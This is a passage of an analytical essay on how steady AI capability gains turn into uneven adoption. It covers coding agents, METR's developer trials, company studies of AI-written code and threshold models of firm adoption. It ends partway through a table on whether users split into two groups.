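Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that building agents early makes later progress smoother, because people find and use the easy improvements while models are still weak. Suppose that work on scaffolds would double the time horizon every year, and that better models alone would double it every six months. If engineers start at once, the two trends combine into steady growth. If nobody builds agents for three years, an eightfold improvement from scaffolds is still available when they begin. If they then catch up in three months, they gain the equivalent of 18 months of model progress on top of the usual trend.

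The argument is strongest for improvements that anyone can discover by experimenting with a scaffold. It is weaker for gains that require expensive training, since outsiders would not capture them even after years of experimenting. Early agents can also attract investment that speeds up the whole field, so progress need not be slower just because it is smoother.

Reasoning models gave each view some support. A small amount of extra training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in the main training run, so developers had been leaving a large overhang of unused capability. But the index was at most about six months ahead of trend when o1-preview appeared, and much of the benefit came over the following two years. Greenblatt was right that the developer's training would matter more than outside scaffolds, at least for general coding.

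Christiano's forecasting record is mixed. In 2023 he expected the gap between a model's immediate answers and its performance with written reasoning and tools to keep growing, and it did. He also guessed that training models directly on the results of their work would make at most a marginal difference, probably less than training on human ratings. Reasoning models clearly contradicted that guess. His view that progress is smooth has more support, because chain-of-thought prompting had shown part of the gain two years before o1-preview. Without that earlier gain, the first reasoning model would probably have looked like a much bigger jump.

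Nobody knows how much of this overhang is left. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 update, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought developers could not keep expanding this training at the same rate for much more than a year. Growth in Epoch's index had not slowed by September 2026, and the index rose 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra. Reasoning training could still have large gains left to produce, or AI's growing role in research could have begun to make up for shrinking gains from that training.

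## What happened when assistants became agents

Programmers are the best group for checking whether steady gains in capability also feel steady to users, because software projects keep a dated history of every change and coding tools log who uses them. At the end of 2025, some programmers changed how they worked within weeks, but the amount of software they finished grew much more slowly.

### From plugins to coding agents

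Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) sort AI coding tools into three generations in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, synchronous agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and asynchronous agents work on assigned tasks alone. The table lists these generations among the other main launches. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) gives launch dates for most of the coding agents.

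| Date | Product | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | GitHub Copilot | Autocomplete for code |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Calls to outside services from a chat |
| 2024 | Devin, Windsurf | An agent that takes whole tasks; an agent inside a code editor |
| February 2025 | Deep Research, Claude Code (preview) | Long web searches that end in a report; an agent that works on the user's own files |
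| May 2025 | Codex (cloud version), Jules | Coding tasks that run in the background on the provider's computers |
| September 2025 | Claude Code 2.0, Copilot coding agent (general release) | A newer model, Sonnet 4.5; background agents for ordinary GitHub customers |
| November–December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Better models for existing agents |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Codex app | Teams of agents; a desktop program for directing them |

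Only some of these launches changed what people did. Plugins let ChatGPT book a restaurant table or pass a calculation to another program, but OpenAI withdrew them about a year later. Autocomplete had more effect. Demirer and colleagues estimate that programmers who adopted it made about 40% more commits, which are saved sets of code changes. METR (2026) reports that a year after its preview, Claude Code was writing about 4% of all commits on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. OpenAI's Codex app had a million active users within days of its launch, according to the blog post *Claude Code #4*, although many had probably used Codex in another form.

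Anthropic released the Claude Code preview on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and version 2.0 with Sonnet 4.5, so the effects of the agent and the models are hard to separate. The models' effect is easier to isolate in November and December 2025, because programmers could run the new models in agents they already had.

### Karpathy's account of December 2025

The strongest report of a sudden change comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* describes a January 2026 post in which he said that in November he had done about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete and left 20% to agents. In December, agents did 80% and he did the rest as edits. He called it the biggest change to his workflow in about two decades of programming and guessed that at least a tenth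 of engineers were going through something similar. A month later he rejected the idea that the change had been gradual, writing that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The Decoder contrasts this with an October 2025 interview in which Karpathy said agents "just don't work". The reversal is smaller than it looks, because in October he was talking about something closer to a replacement employee. He complained that agents could not learn on the job or reliably operate a computer, and he expected those problems would take about a decade to solve. Willison (2025) agreed that such agents were not coming that year, but added that good coding agents "are here already". By November, Karpathy was giving agents a fifth of his coding.

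Willison (2026) thought a smooth trend could have produced this change by crossing a threshold that mattered to him. On 4 January, he described the new models as incrementally better in a way that tipped them over "an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems came within reach. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) adopts the same explanation.

In the simplest version of this explanation, Karpathy decided task by task, handing over whatever the agent was likely enough to get right. That is hard to believe given how little the agents seem to have improved. METR's 50% time horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to six for GPT-5.2. On a success-duration curve as steep as METR's, with a slope of about −2, that would raise an agent's chance of success on a typical borderline task from 50% to 54%. For this to explain his shift, about 60% of his work would have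 had to lie within that narrow band.

Two other factors make this explanation more plausible. First, he may have been comparing the December agents with ones he had last tested seriously in the summer. The time horizon doubled between GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2, which on the same curve raises the success rate on a borderline task from 50% to 65%. Second, he was choosing between two ways of working. Directing agents requires a programmer to write instructions, set up tests and read code she did not write, so switching back and forth for every small task makes little sense. Most of the work can therefore move at once when directing agents becomes the better method overall.

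The models may also have improved suddenly in some quality that the time horizon measures badly. Karpathy mentioned that agents stayed coherent over long tasks and kept trying where a person would have given up. METR had too little data on long tasks to rule out such a jump.

Other programmers noticed the change at other times, which favours the threshold explanation. A participant in METR's 2025 trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that models had already become strikingly more capable since February of that year. Willison was satisfied with coding agents by October. Adam Tornhill, whom Fowler quotes, wrote code by hand for the last time in late 2025, without realising it then.

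Still, many people did name the same few weeks. The releases were close together, and Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, counts five changes in which model people considered the best in November alone. Fowler points out that Christmas then gave people with busy jobs two weeks to try the new models. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, made only scattered contributions to software projects between June and November, but his activity chart, which Willison published, rises sharply from December. The chart shows when Lütke changed his habits, but not how much of the change was due to better models and how much to having time off.

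*The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, by addyo, suggests that Karpathy's experience applies more to new or personal projects than to old company software.

### Developers' figures for AI-written code

Google and Anthropic both report that AI has come to write most of their new code. Google said in October 2024 that AI wrote about 25% of its new code, and later reported 50% and then 75%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

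These figures are too sparse to date a jump. Anthropic's two figures fit either a steady rise of about 5 points a month or a leap in December with little change before or after. The figures are also self-reported by companies that sell the tools, and definitions vary. According to addyo, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in early 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of "our code" came from Claude Code and Opus 4.5. Anthropic's later figure was lower, so Cherny probably meant his own team's code. A company could also raise the share of code written by agents by letting them write longer code.

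*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a better data series, drawn from a mid-sized software company's internal records. The company's programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging the code into the main program. Between the middle of 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from very little to about 90%, and it rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5. This is the best support for Karpathy's date from outside his own circle, though the researchers did not control how the company applied the label. They also note that staff adopted new models some time after release, as the company rolled them out.

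### METR's trials of experienced developers

Programmers can hand most of their typing to an agent and still not finish sooner. METR tested this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*.

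This was hard to reconcile with METR's own time horizons, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. METR therefore gave that model 18 tasks from two of the projects, which had taken people 1.3 hours on average, and let it work alone in a simple scaffold. The agent passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs, about the rate expected from its time horizon. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions in full and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes. Every one had at least three kinds of fault, such as missing tests, poor documentation or badly formatted code.

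The reviewers estimated that these submissions would take 42 minutes each to repair, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. By that estimate, the agent would still have saved time, because 42 minutes is a little more than half of 1.3 hours. But the reviewers had a finished human solution to compare with. A developer without one has to work out what is wrong before fixing it, and the estimate leaves out that time. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, so an agent's first draft might be more useful elsewhere.

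METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results point to a speed-up:

| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

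METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those in the trial held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some from taking part. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so METR could not measure exactly how long their tasks took. The missing people and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger than it measured.

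The developers' own examples are a poor way to fill the gap because they can overstate the time AI saves. A task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without saves 18 hours only if someone would otherwise have spent the 20. Epoch AI makes this point about OpenAI's Codex project, where some of the code would have been too expensive to write by hand.

Surveys report larger gains than the trials. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. They made the first estimate from memory a year later, and it covers a time when the trial was finding a slowdown. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the trial had been. I trust the direction of these answers more than their size, and three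 estimates a year apart cannot show whether anything changed in December.

### One company's attempt to double its output

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The engineers had unlimited access to commercial AI tools, so the results are closer to a best case than to an industry average.

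The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use did not change in those months. Directly comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already far more productive before they had the tools.

Almost nothing changed on the date of the announcement, and the company approached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% on starting to use AI, then kept climbing with use and reached twice its old level after roughly nine months. That later growth was between 6% and 7% a month, so the initial rise equaled less than two months of it. Developers also started at different times, so even the initial rise appeared gradually in the company's average.

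Developers who kept using AI through these months gained practice but also got Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so some of the later climb may come from practice and some from better models. The logs do not record who used which model, and He and colleagues could not distinguish the gains under the three model generations. With stricter controls for the calendar month, they estimate a gain of 1.5 times rather than 2. The share of code that agents wrote rose fastest after Opus 4.5, but output did not show a matching jump.

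The additional pull requests were larger than before and included more new features and bug fixes, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The gains were greatest in code repositories created since 2022 and barely visible in older ones, which fits addyo's suspicion about old company software.

### From lines of code to finished software

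A merged pull request is still an intermediate product. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the later stages as well, up to the release of a new version to users. They matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Their estimates combine the effects of autocomplete and both kinds of agent:

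| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. People may take up an agent just as they start a large project, which would inflate all of these figures. Demirer and colleagues tried to guard against this by matching on the previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same test on coding tools without AI. They also found that the AI tools' effects followed the timing of major model launches, so launches seem to affect activity, even though He and colleagues could not detect their effect in one company's output.

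Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an invented example, take a single stage in which code and human effort have equal weight:

*output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)*

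The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If both inputs and output start at 1, doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. Adding more code beyond that has no noticeable effect. A large jump in what agents can write would therefore produce only a small jump in what reaches users, unless review and release also got faster.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new apps have increased since mid-2025, accelerating sharply in Apple's store but changing little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

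### How much supervision remains

More than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range had needed human intervention, according to company figures from September 2026 that Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A success rate that includes those tasks isn't directly comparable with METR's time horizons, which count only unaided runs. For example, if 80 of 100 tasks succeed and half of those needed help, the agent completed only 40 by itself.

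Karpathy, too, advised anyone with code they care about to watch the agents "like a hawk". In his experience, they no longer made simple syntax errors, but they made wrong assumptions and carried on without checking them, and they sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. *Claude Code #4* quotes a member of OpenAI's Codex team as saying that Codex now largely builds itself and is limited by how fast people can help and supervise it.

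At the company with the doubling target, people supervised code changes less closely. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Even so, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse or fix. This suggests that obvious faults did not become more common, but design problems can take longer to appear than the study lasted.

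### Other office work

No other profession has a comparable record, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software. Anthropic offered other office workers the same kind of agent in Claude Cowork, and in early 2026 released 11 plugins for it, covering fields such as sales, finance and law. Software shares immediately fell by about 6% and legal services shares by about 7%, according to posts that *Claude Code #4* quotes. The blog argued that investors had reacted to old news, since anyone following coding agents could have expected such a product. Share prices can change in a day because they depend on what investors expect, but a law firm that buys the plugin still has to find out which of its work the agent can do.

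## How gradual improvement can produce slow or sudden adoption

A law firm that buys an AI agent for reviewing contracts still has to decide which contracts to give it. The firm must first connect the agent to its files, someone has to check the agent's work, and some of its reviews will be wrong. A short formula for these costs shows why an agent can be profitable for one firm but not for another, and how the same steady rise in success rates can lead to either slow or sudden adoption.

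### When handing over a task pays

Five quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the agent completes a task acceptably;
- *V*, the value of a success, compared with what the firm would have done without the agent;
- *L*, the loss from a failure, including the cost of redoing the work;
- *k*, the cost of running the agent and checking the result, paid on every task;
- *F*, the one-time set-up cost, spread over *N* tasks.

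On average, a task brings in *pV* and costs (1 − *p*)*L* + *k* + *F/N*. Delegation pays when the first amount is larger than the second, which happens when

*p > (L + k + F/N) / (V + L)*

The right-hand side is the firm's adoption threshold, the success rate above which it gains by handing the task to an agent. Suppose each success is worth $100, each failure costs $50, running and checking the agent costs $20 per task, and set-up costs $1,000 once. A firm with 50 such tasks pays $20 of set-up per task, so its threshold is 60%. With 20 tasks, the threshold is 80%. With 10, it is 113%, so even a perfect agent would lose the firm money.

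Expensive failures raise the threshold to nearly 100%. If a mistake costs $1,000 instead of $50, the firm with 50 tasks needs a success rate of about 95%. An agent that improved by 8 percentage points a year would get from 70% to 95% in about three years, but the last errors are usually the hardest to remove. The same rise would take about five years on the logistic curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to workers' ratings.

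Checking can help if it catches mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. If the firm with 50 tasks spends another $10 per task on checks that cut the loss from each failure from $50 to $10, its threshold falls from 60% to 55%. Programmers probably took up agents early partly because most software projects already have automatic tests.

A firm that has just crossed its threshold gains almost nothing. At a success rate of 68%, the firm with the 60% threshold makes $12 per task, or $600 in all. The number of adopters can therefore rise sharply in a year when the total value they get from AI rises only a little.

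### From one firm to a population

The share of firms that have adopted is the share whose thresholds lie below the current success rate. Suppose the thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70%, and the success rate rises by 8 points a year, near the bottom of the range Mertens and colleagues found for text tasks. Adoption goes from 16% to 84% as the success rate rises from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it. That takes nine months if the standard deviation is 3 points, and 3.75 years if it is 15 points.

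| Year | Success rate | Adoption, narrow spread (3 points) | Adoption, wide spread (15 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 62% | 0.4% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 78% | 99.6% | 70% |
| 4 | 86% | 100% | 86% |

In the narrow case, the agent improves by 8 points each year, but adoption rises by less than half a point in the first year and by about 50 points in the second. At the first year's pace, the second year's gain would have taken more than a century.

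Real firms also get different success rates from the same agent, because some have tidy files and standard contracts while others keep half their records on paper. Adoption depends on the gap between each firm's success rate and its own threshold. If success rates and thresholds vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 3 points, the standard deviation of the gap is √(10² + 3²), or 10.4 points. Adoption then takes 2.6 years to go from 16% to 84% instead of nine months, even though the firms' costs are as similar as before.

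The calculation also assumes that firms act as soon as delegation becomes profitable. In practice, they have to notice that it is profitable, find a budget and train people. If that takes one firm a year and another four, adoption will be gradual no matter how similar their thresholds are.

### What bunches thresholds together

One cause of sudden adoption is a common product, because everyone who buys it faces much the same price and set-up. ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months of its launch, when trying it took hardly any set-up and a bad answer did little harm. According to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, ChatGPT then apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Many people had a low threshold for trying a chatbot, but that is weak evidence about their thresholds for relying on one at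 work.

The newsletter has a better example of a cost that fell for everyone at once. Nearly a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 came with a switcher that picked the model automatically, and use of reasoning rose dramatically. Knowing that these models existed and selecting one from a menu seems a tiny cost, but it had been enough to keep nearly everyone away. (Some of the rise reflects OpenAI's decision rather than the users', since the switcher chose for them.)

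Rules can have a similar effect. If hospitals may not use a diagnostic agent until a regulator approves it, however high its success rate, hundreds may be ready to start the day after approval. A missing feature can also delay adoption across a whole trade. If most small accountancy firms use the same bookkeeping program and agents cannot operate it, a single connector could bring many of them over their thresholds at once.

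Competition adds to the bunching because a firm may gain more from adopting once its rivals have. If rivals' lower prices raise the value of a successful task from $100 to $150, the threshold for the firm with 20 tasks falls from 80% to 60%. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's views, suggests that nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries could out-compete cautious ones. Manheim, commenting on Aschenbrenner's essays, expects waves of bankruptcies among firms that adapt slowly, but also some delay while their assets change hands.

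### What spreads them

Firms differ in how much a mistake costs them, how much checking they need, what data they may share and how many tasks they have. How much the number of tasks matters depends on the set-up cost. The next table uses the figures from the first example, changing only *F*.

| Number of tasks | Threshold with $1,000 set-up | Threshold with $100 set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 47% |
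| 50 | 60% | 48% |
| 20 | 80% | 50% |
| 15 | 91% | 51% |
| 10 | out of reach | 53% |

Cheaper set-up lowers all the thresholds and brings them closer together. If the agent succeeds 55% of the time, only the largest of these firms would pay $1,000 to use it, but all five would pay $100. A fall in set-up costs is therefore an especially plausible cause of sudden adoption.

Thresholds can also be close together within each industry but differ between industries. Suppose five industries of equal size have average thresholds of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each industry would go from 16% to 84% adoption in nine months, which would seem sudden to people working in it. Across all five, adoption would take five years to go from 10% to 90%.

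### Aschenbrenner's sonic boom

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that the work needed to set up a model will shrink in this way. He compares GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents or met the team. Firms can get value out of such models, but only after "tons of schlep", the tedious work of changing how people do things and building infrastructure around the model. An AI that could act as a drop-in remote worker would need much less of this. It would join video calls, read shared files, use the company's software and work independently for weeks to finish a project, so a firm could bring it in much like a new employee.

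Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that integrating the intermediate models will take longer than building the drop-in worker. Firms would then still be underusing the older models when the drop-in worker arrived, and the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous", which he calls a "sonic boom" effect. He expects something like the drop-in worker by the end of 2027 but does not say how long integration would take. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, notes that he invests in AI and so is not a disinterested party.

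A drop-in worker would lower *F*, the set-up cost, for every firm at once. This matters for his claim about economic value because total value grows differently when *p*, the success rate, rises gradually. In that case, each firm's gain is close to zero when it adopts, so total value climbs smoothly even if the number of adopters jumps. If set-up costs collapse instead, many firms start with a large gain. At a success rate of 80%, the firm with 10 tasks had no reason to use the agent when set-up cost $1,000, but it gains $400 immediately if set-up costs $100.

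Suppose intermediate models would be worth $100 billion a year to an economy that had fully integrated them, and firms complete a fifth of that integration each year. After three years, they are getting $60 billion a year from the models. Then a drop-in worker worth $200 billion a year arrives, and firms install it in six months. Annual value rises by $140 billion in those six months, compared with $10 billion at the earlier pace. Of that increase, $40 billion comes from a capability overhang on the users' side, since the older models could already have provided it. The other $100 billion comes from a better system that firms can install quickly. Underuse of the older models makes the jump larger, but in this example most of it would happen anyway.

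Rapid progress may also discourage firms from integrating the intermediate models. Aschenbrenner doesn't make this argument, but it would support his case. A firm with 50 tasks a year that expects to keep an agent for three years spreads the $1,000 integration cost over 150 tasks, which gives a threshold of 51%. If it expects a better agent in four months, it can spread the cost over only about 17 tasks, which raises the threshold to 87%, so it might be sensible to wait.

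The post that Manheim was commenting on offers a different reading, in which Aschenbrenner does not much mind how quickly ordinary businesses adopt drop-in workers, because his larger scenario depends on AI companies using them for their own research. That may well be right about the scenario, but it leaves the sonic boom unsupported, because a few AI companies could automate their research while the rest of the economy adopted slowly.

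### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

The best-known opposing argument is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but reject the idea that this would cause sudden economic effects, because developers must first turn methods into products and firms must then reorganise around those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the whole process to take decades.

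Their main historical case is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing electric power until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained people. Industries had to learn how to do this by experiment. In the formula, most of *F* was the cost of reorganising, and cheaper or better dynamos did little to reduce it.

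They think much of the set-up work for AI will be like this. A lot of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, such as which client wants a phone call before a bill arrives. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy also limit what firms can share with AI developers. An agent may therefore have to learn some jobs separately in each organisation, and one firm's *F* would do little to reduce the next firm's. People often call this the last mile, after the final stretch of a delivery network, which is expensive because it has to reach every house.

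The harm that failures can cause also slows adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or insurance risks. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Safety is a major reason, since it is hard to test a complex model for every situation in which it may be used. A hospital tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which helps predict sepsis only after someone has spotted it. A hospital that had used the tested accuracy as *p* in the formula would have adopted a tool whose real accuracy was well below the hospital's threshold.

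"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that each new method can reduce the effort needed to make a computer do a new task, a pattern it calls the ladder of generality. Machine learning replaced much hand-written logic with training examples, and language models made it very easy to build a translation program. But the paper argues that this hasn't happened for consequential work in the real world. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of improvement had to wait for cautious tests on real roads.

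AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) expresses extreme scepticism that agents could be drop-in workers, replacing people without careful evaluation and integration. It also predicts that useful products will cross the threshold at very different times in different sectors, so the thresholds in the formula would be widely spread.

In the Asterisk debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that AI systems could learn to handle unusual cases, but that they would often have to do so inside real organisations, on real tasks. Ajeya Cotra identified the weak point in this argument when she asked what would happen if models got better at transferring what they learn from areas with plentiful data to areas without it. A model trained on thousands of simulated offices might then need only a few days in a real one, and *F* would fall across the economy. Second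 Thoughts similarly suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to restructure jobs to suit earlier machines. Current agents can read a firm's files, but they don't have access to knowledge that nobody wrote down.

### Tasks that hold back the rest of a job

Even an agent that needs no set-up might add little if people still have to do other parts of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) focus on these bottleneck tasks in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They describe office work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering a result for which people are accountable. AI has compressed the middle layer, but the other two still depend on people who understand the system and the business.

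Software is a hard test for their view because it has few regulatory barriers and they describe adoption there as exceptionally rapid. Studies have found that developers spend anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding. If an agent did all the coding instantly, a developer at the low end could finish about 10% more work (1/0.91) and one at the high end about 2.6 times as much (1/0.39). A 10% gain supports their argument well, but a 2.6-fold gain would be enormous, so the argument depends heavily on how much time developers typically spend coding.

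A bottleneck also raises the adoption threshold. If the firm with 50 tasks can review and release only 30 of them, the average value of a successful task falls from $100 to $60, and the firm's threshold rises from 60% to 82%. This could help explain why, in the study by Demirer and colleagues, programmers produced much more code but releases rose by only 30%.

Epoch AI has estimated how much such bottlenecks would limit a drop-in remote worker across the US economy. It used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in the O\*NET catalogue and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. The five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only 13% of occupations. A drop-in remote worker could therefore fill few jobs unless someone rearranged the work.

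How much the economy would grow depends on how easily remote work can replace other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. As a pessimistic case, Epoch AI assumed 0.5, a value researchers often use for food and other goods. Unlimited remote work would then raise output to at most 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its current level, because the other 66% of work would limit it. If half the displaced workers moved into that other work, output would roughly double. With an elasticity of 10, it would grow more than tenfold. Epoch AI considered this high case more likely, partly because US output fell only about 9% at the start of the pandemic, when roughly a third of workers moved to working from home.

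The pandemic is weak evidence for this. People mostly did their old jobs from home, which shows that more tasks can be done at a distance than anyone had thought. It does not show that a firm can replace its remaining in-person work with more remote work. Epoch AI acknowledges this alternative reading and replies that the effect of automation would be very large either way, since more tasks would then be open to AI. Its pessimistic case may also not be pessimistic enough. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between successive stages of software work, and the same formula with that value limits growth to about 15% before anyone changes jobs. (Their estimate is for stages of a single production process, and an economy has more room to adjust, because buyers can switch to whatever AI has made cheap.)

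Change can be sudden when the last bottleneck is removed. If AI takes over four-fifths of a job, the person doing the rest can get through at most five times as much work. At nine-tenths the limit is ten times, and once the last task is automated, human labor no longer limits output. The final piece of automation can therefore add more than everything before it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the last task won't be automated, because people will move on to harder decisions and because societies can use law and professional norms to keep humans accountable. Here they are predicting what people will choose, and better models could put a lot of pressure on people to choose otherwise.

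### Which assumptions have held so far

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on models improving faster than firms can integrate them, and there is good evidence that they have. At the company studied by He and colleagues, developers doubled their output after about nine months of using AI. During that period, Anthropic released two new versions of Opus within three months of each other. ChatGPT users also neglected its reasoning models, which is another sign that users often lag behind what is available.

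He also needs setup to become far easier across most remote work, and so far this has happened mainly in programming. A coding agent can read the whole project and run its tests a few minutes after installation. Programmers such as Karpathy could switch within weeks partly because they had so little to install. In other industries, AI developers are still putting their own resources into integration. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which it would hardly need to do if its agents were ready to use once installed.

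Firms have not replaced many workers with agents either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. This result is consistent with both slow diffusion and Aschenbrenner's account, in which little happens until the drop-in worker arrives, so we can't use it to choose between them.

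Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people remaining responsible for deciding and delivering, but the evidence supports this assumption less well. They treat poorly supervised agents as rare exceptions that make the news because they are shocking, though they also call the lack of data on such use a critical gap. A study by He and colleagues provides some of that data from one company, where people came to supervise code changes less closely. One company is weak evidence about hospitals or courts, but it shows that people's role in delivery can shrink without any change in the law, and that a target from management may be enough to cause this.

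Their timescale of decades rests mostly on earlier technologies, none of which could help with its own integration. They grant in their newsletter that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. I think their claim that thresholds vary widely between sectors is much safer than their claim that set-up costs will stay high. The most useful measure to watch is how long a new customer takes to go from buying an agent to trusting it with a first unsupervised task. In programming, this can take an afternoon. If the time falls from months to days in law firms and insurance offices, the kind of jump Aschenbrenner describes becomes much more likely.

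## Whether users are splitting into two groups

A firm that trusts an agent with unsupervised work will use AI far more than one whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot a question. If most adopters end up near one of these extremes, the population becomes bimodal, with two separate peaks and few people in between. OpenAI has described something like this since January 2026. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, writes of a gap "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else". (He heads OpenAI's programme for governments.)

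The company's figures leave little doubt that adopters differ greatly in how much work they give to AI and how demanding that work is. But a distribution can be very unequal and still have one peak, as incomes usually do. The number of peaks matters for the speed of adoption. If there is one broad peak, each improvement in the models should deepen many people's use a little. If there are two, most light users could continue as they are for a long time and then deepen their use at about the same time.

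### How similar people could end up far apart

Learning to direct an agent takes time before it saves any. If a worker needs ten hours to set one up and learn how it behaves, and each task she hands over then saves half an hour, she needs 20 suitable tasks to break even in the first year. Of five workers with 5, 15, 25, 40 and 80 such tasks, the first two won't use the agent and the other three will hand over every suitable task. This leaves a gap in the distribution of use between zero and 20 tasks. A chatbot needs almost no set-up, so occasional use is worthwhile. Two peaks in usage are therefore more likely to form with agents than with chatbots.

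Practice can split users into two groups even when they have the same work. In this invented example, a worker who delegates *n* tasks a week to a model gets acceptable results at a rate of 50% plus 2 percentage points per task, up to 90% at 20 tasks, because practice teaches her what to delegate and how to describe it. Each month, she delegates two more tasks a week if her success rate was above her adoption threshold of 60%, and two fewer if it was below.

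| Month | Tasks a week, starting at 6 | Success | Tasks a week, starting at 4 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 62% | 4 | 58% |
| 1 | 8 | 66% | 2 | 54% |
| 2 | 10 | 70% | 0 | – |
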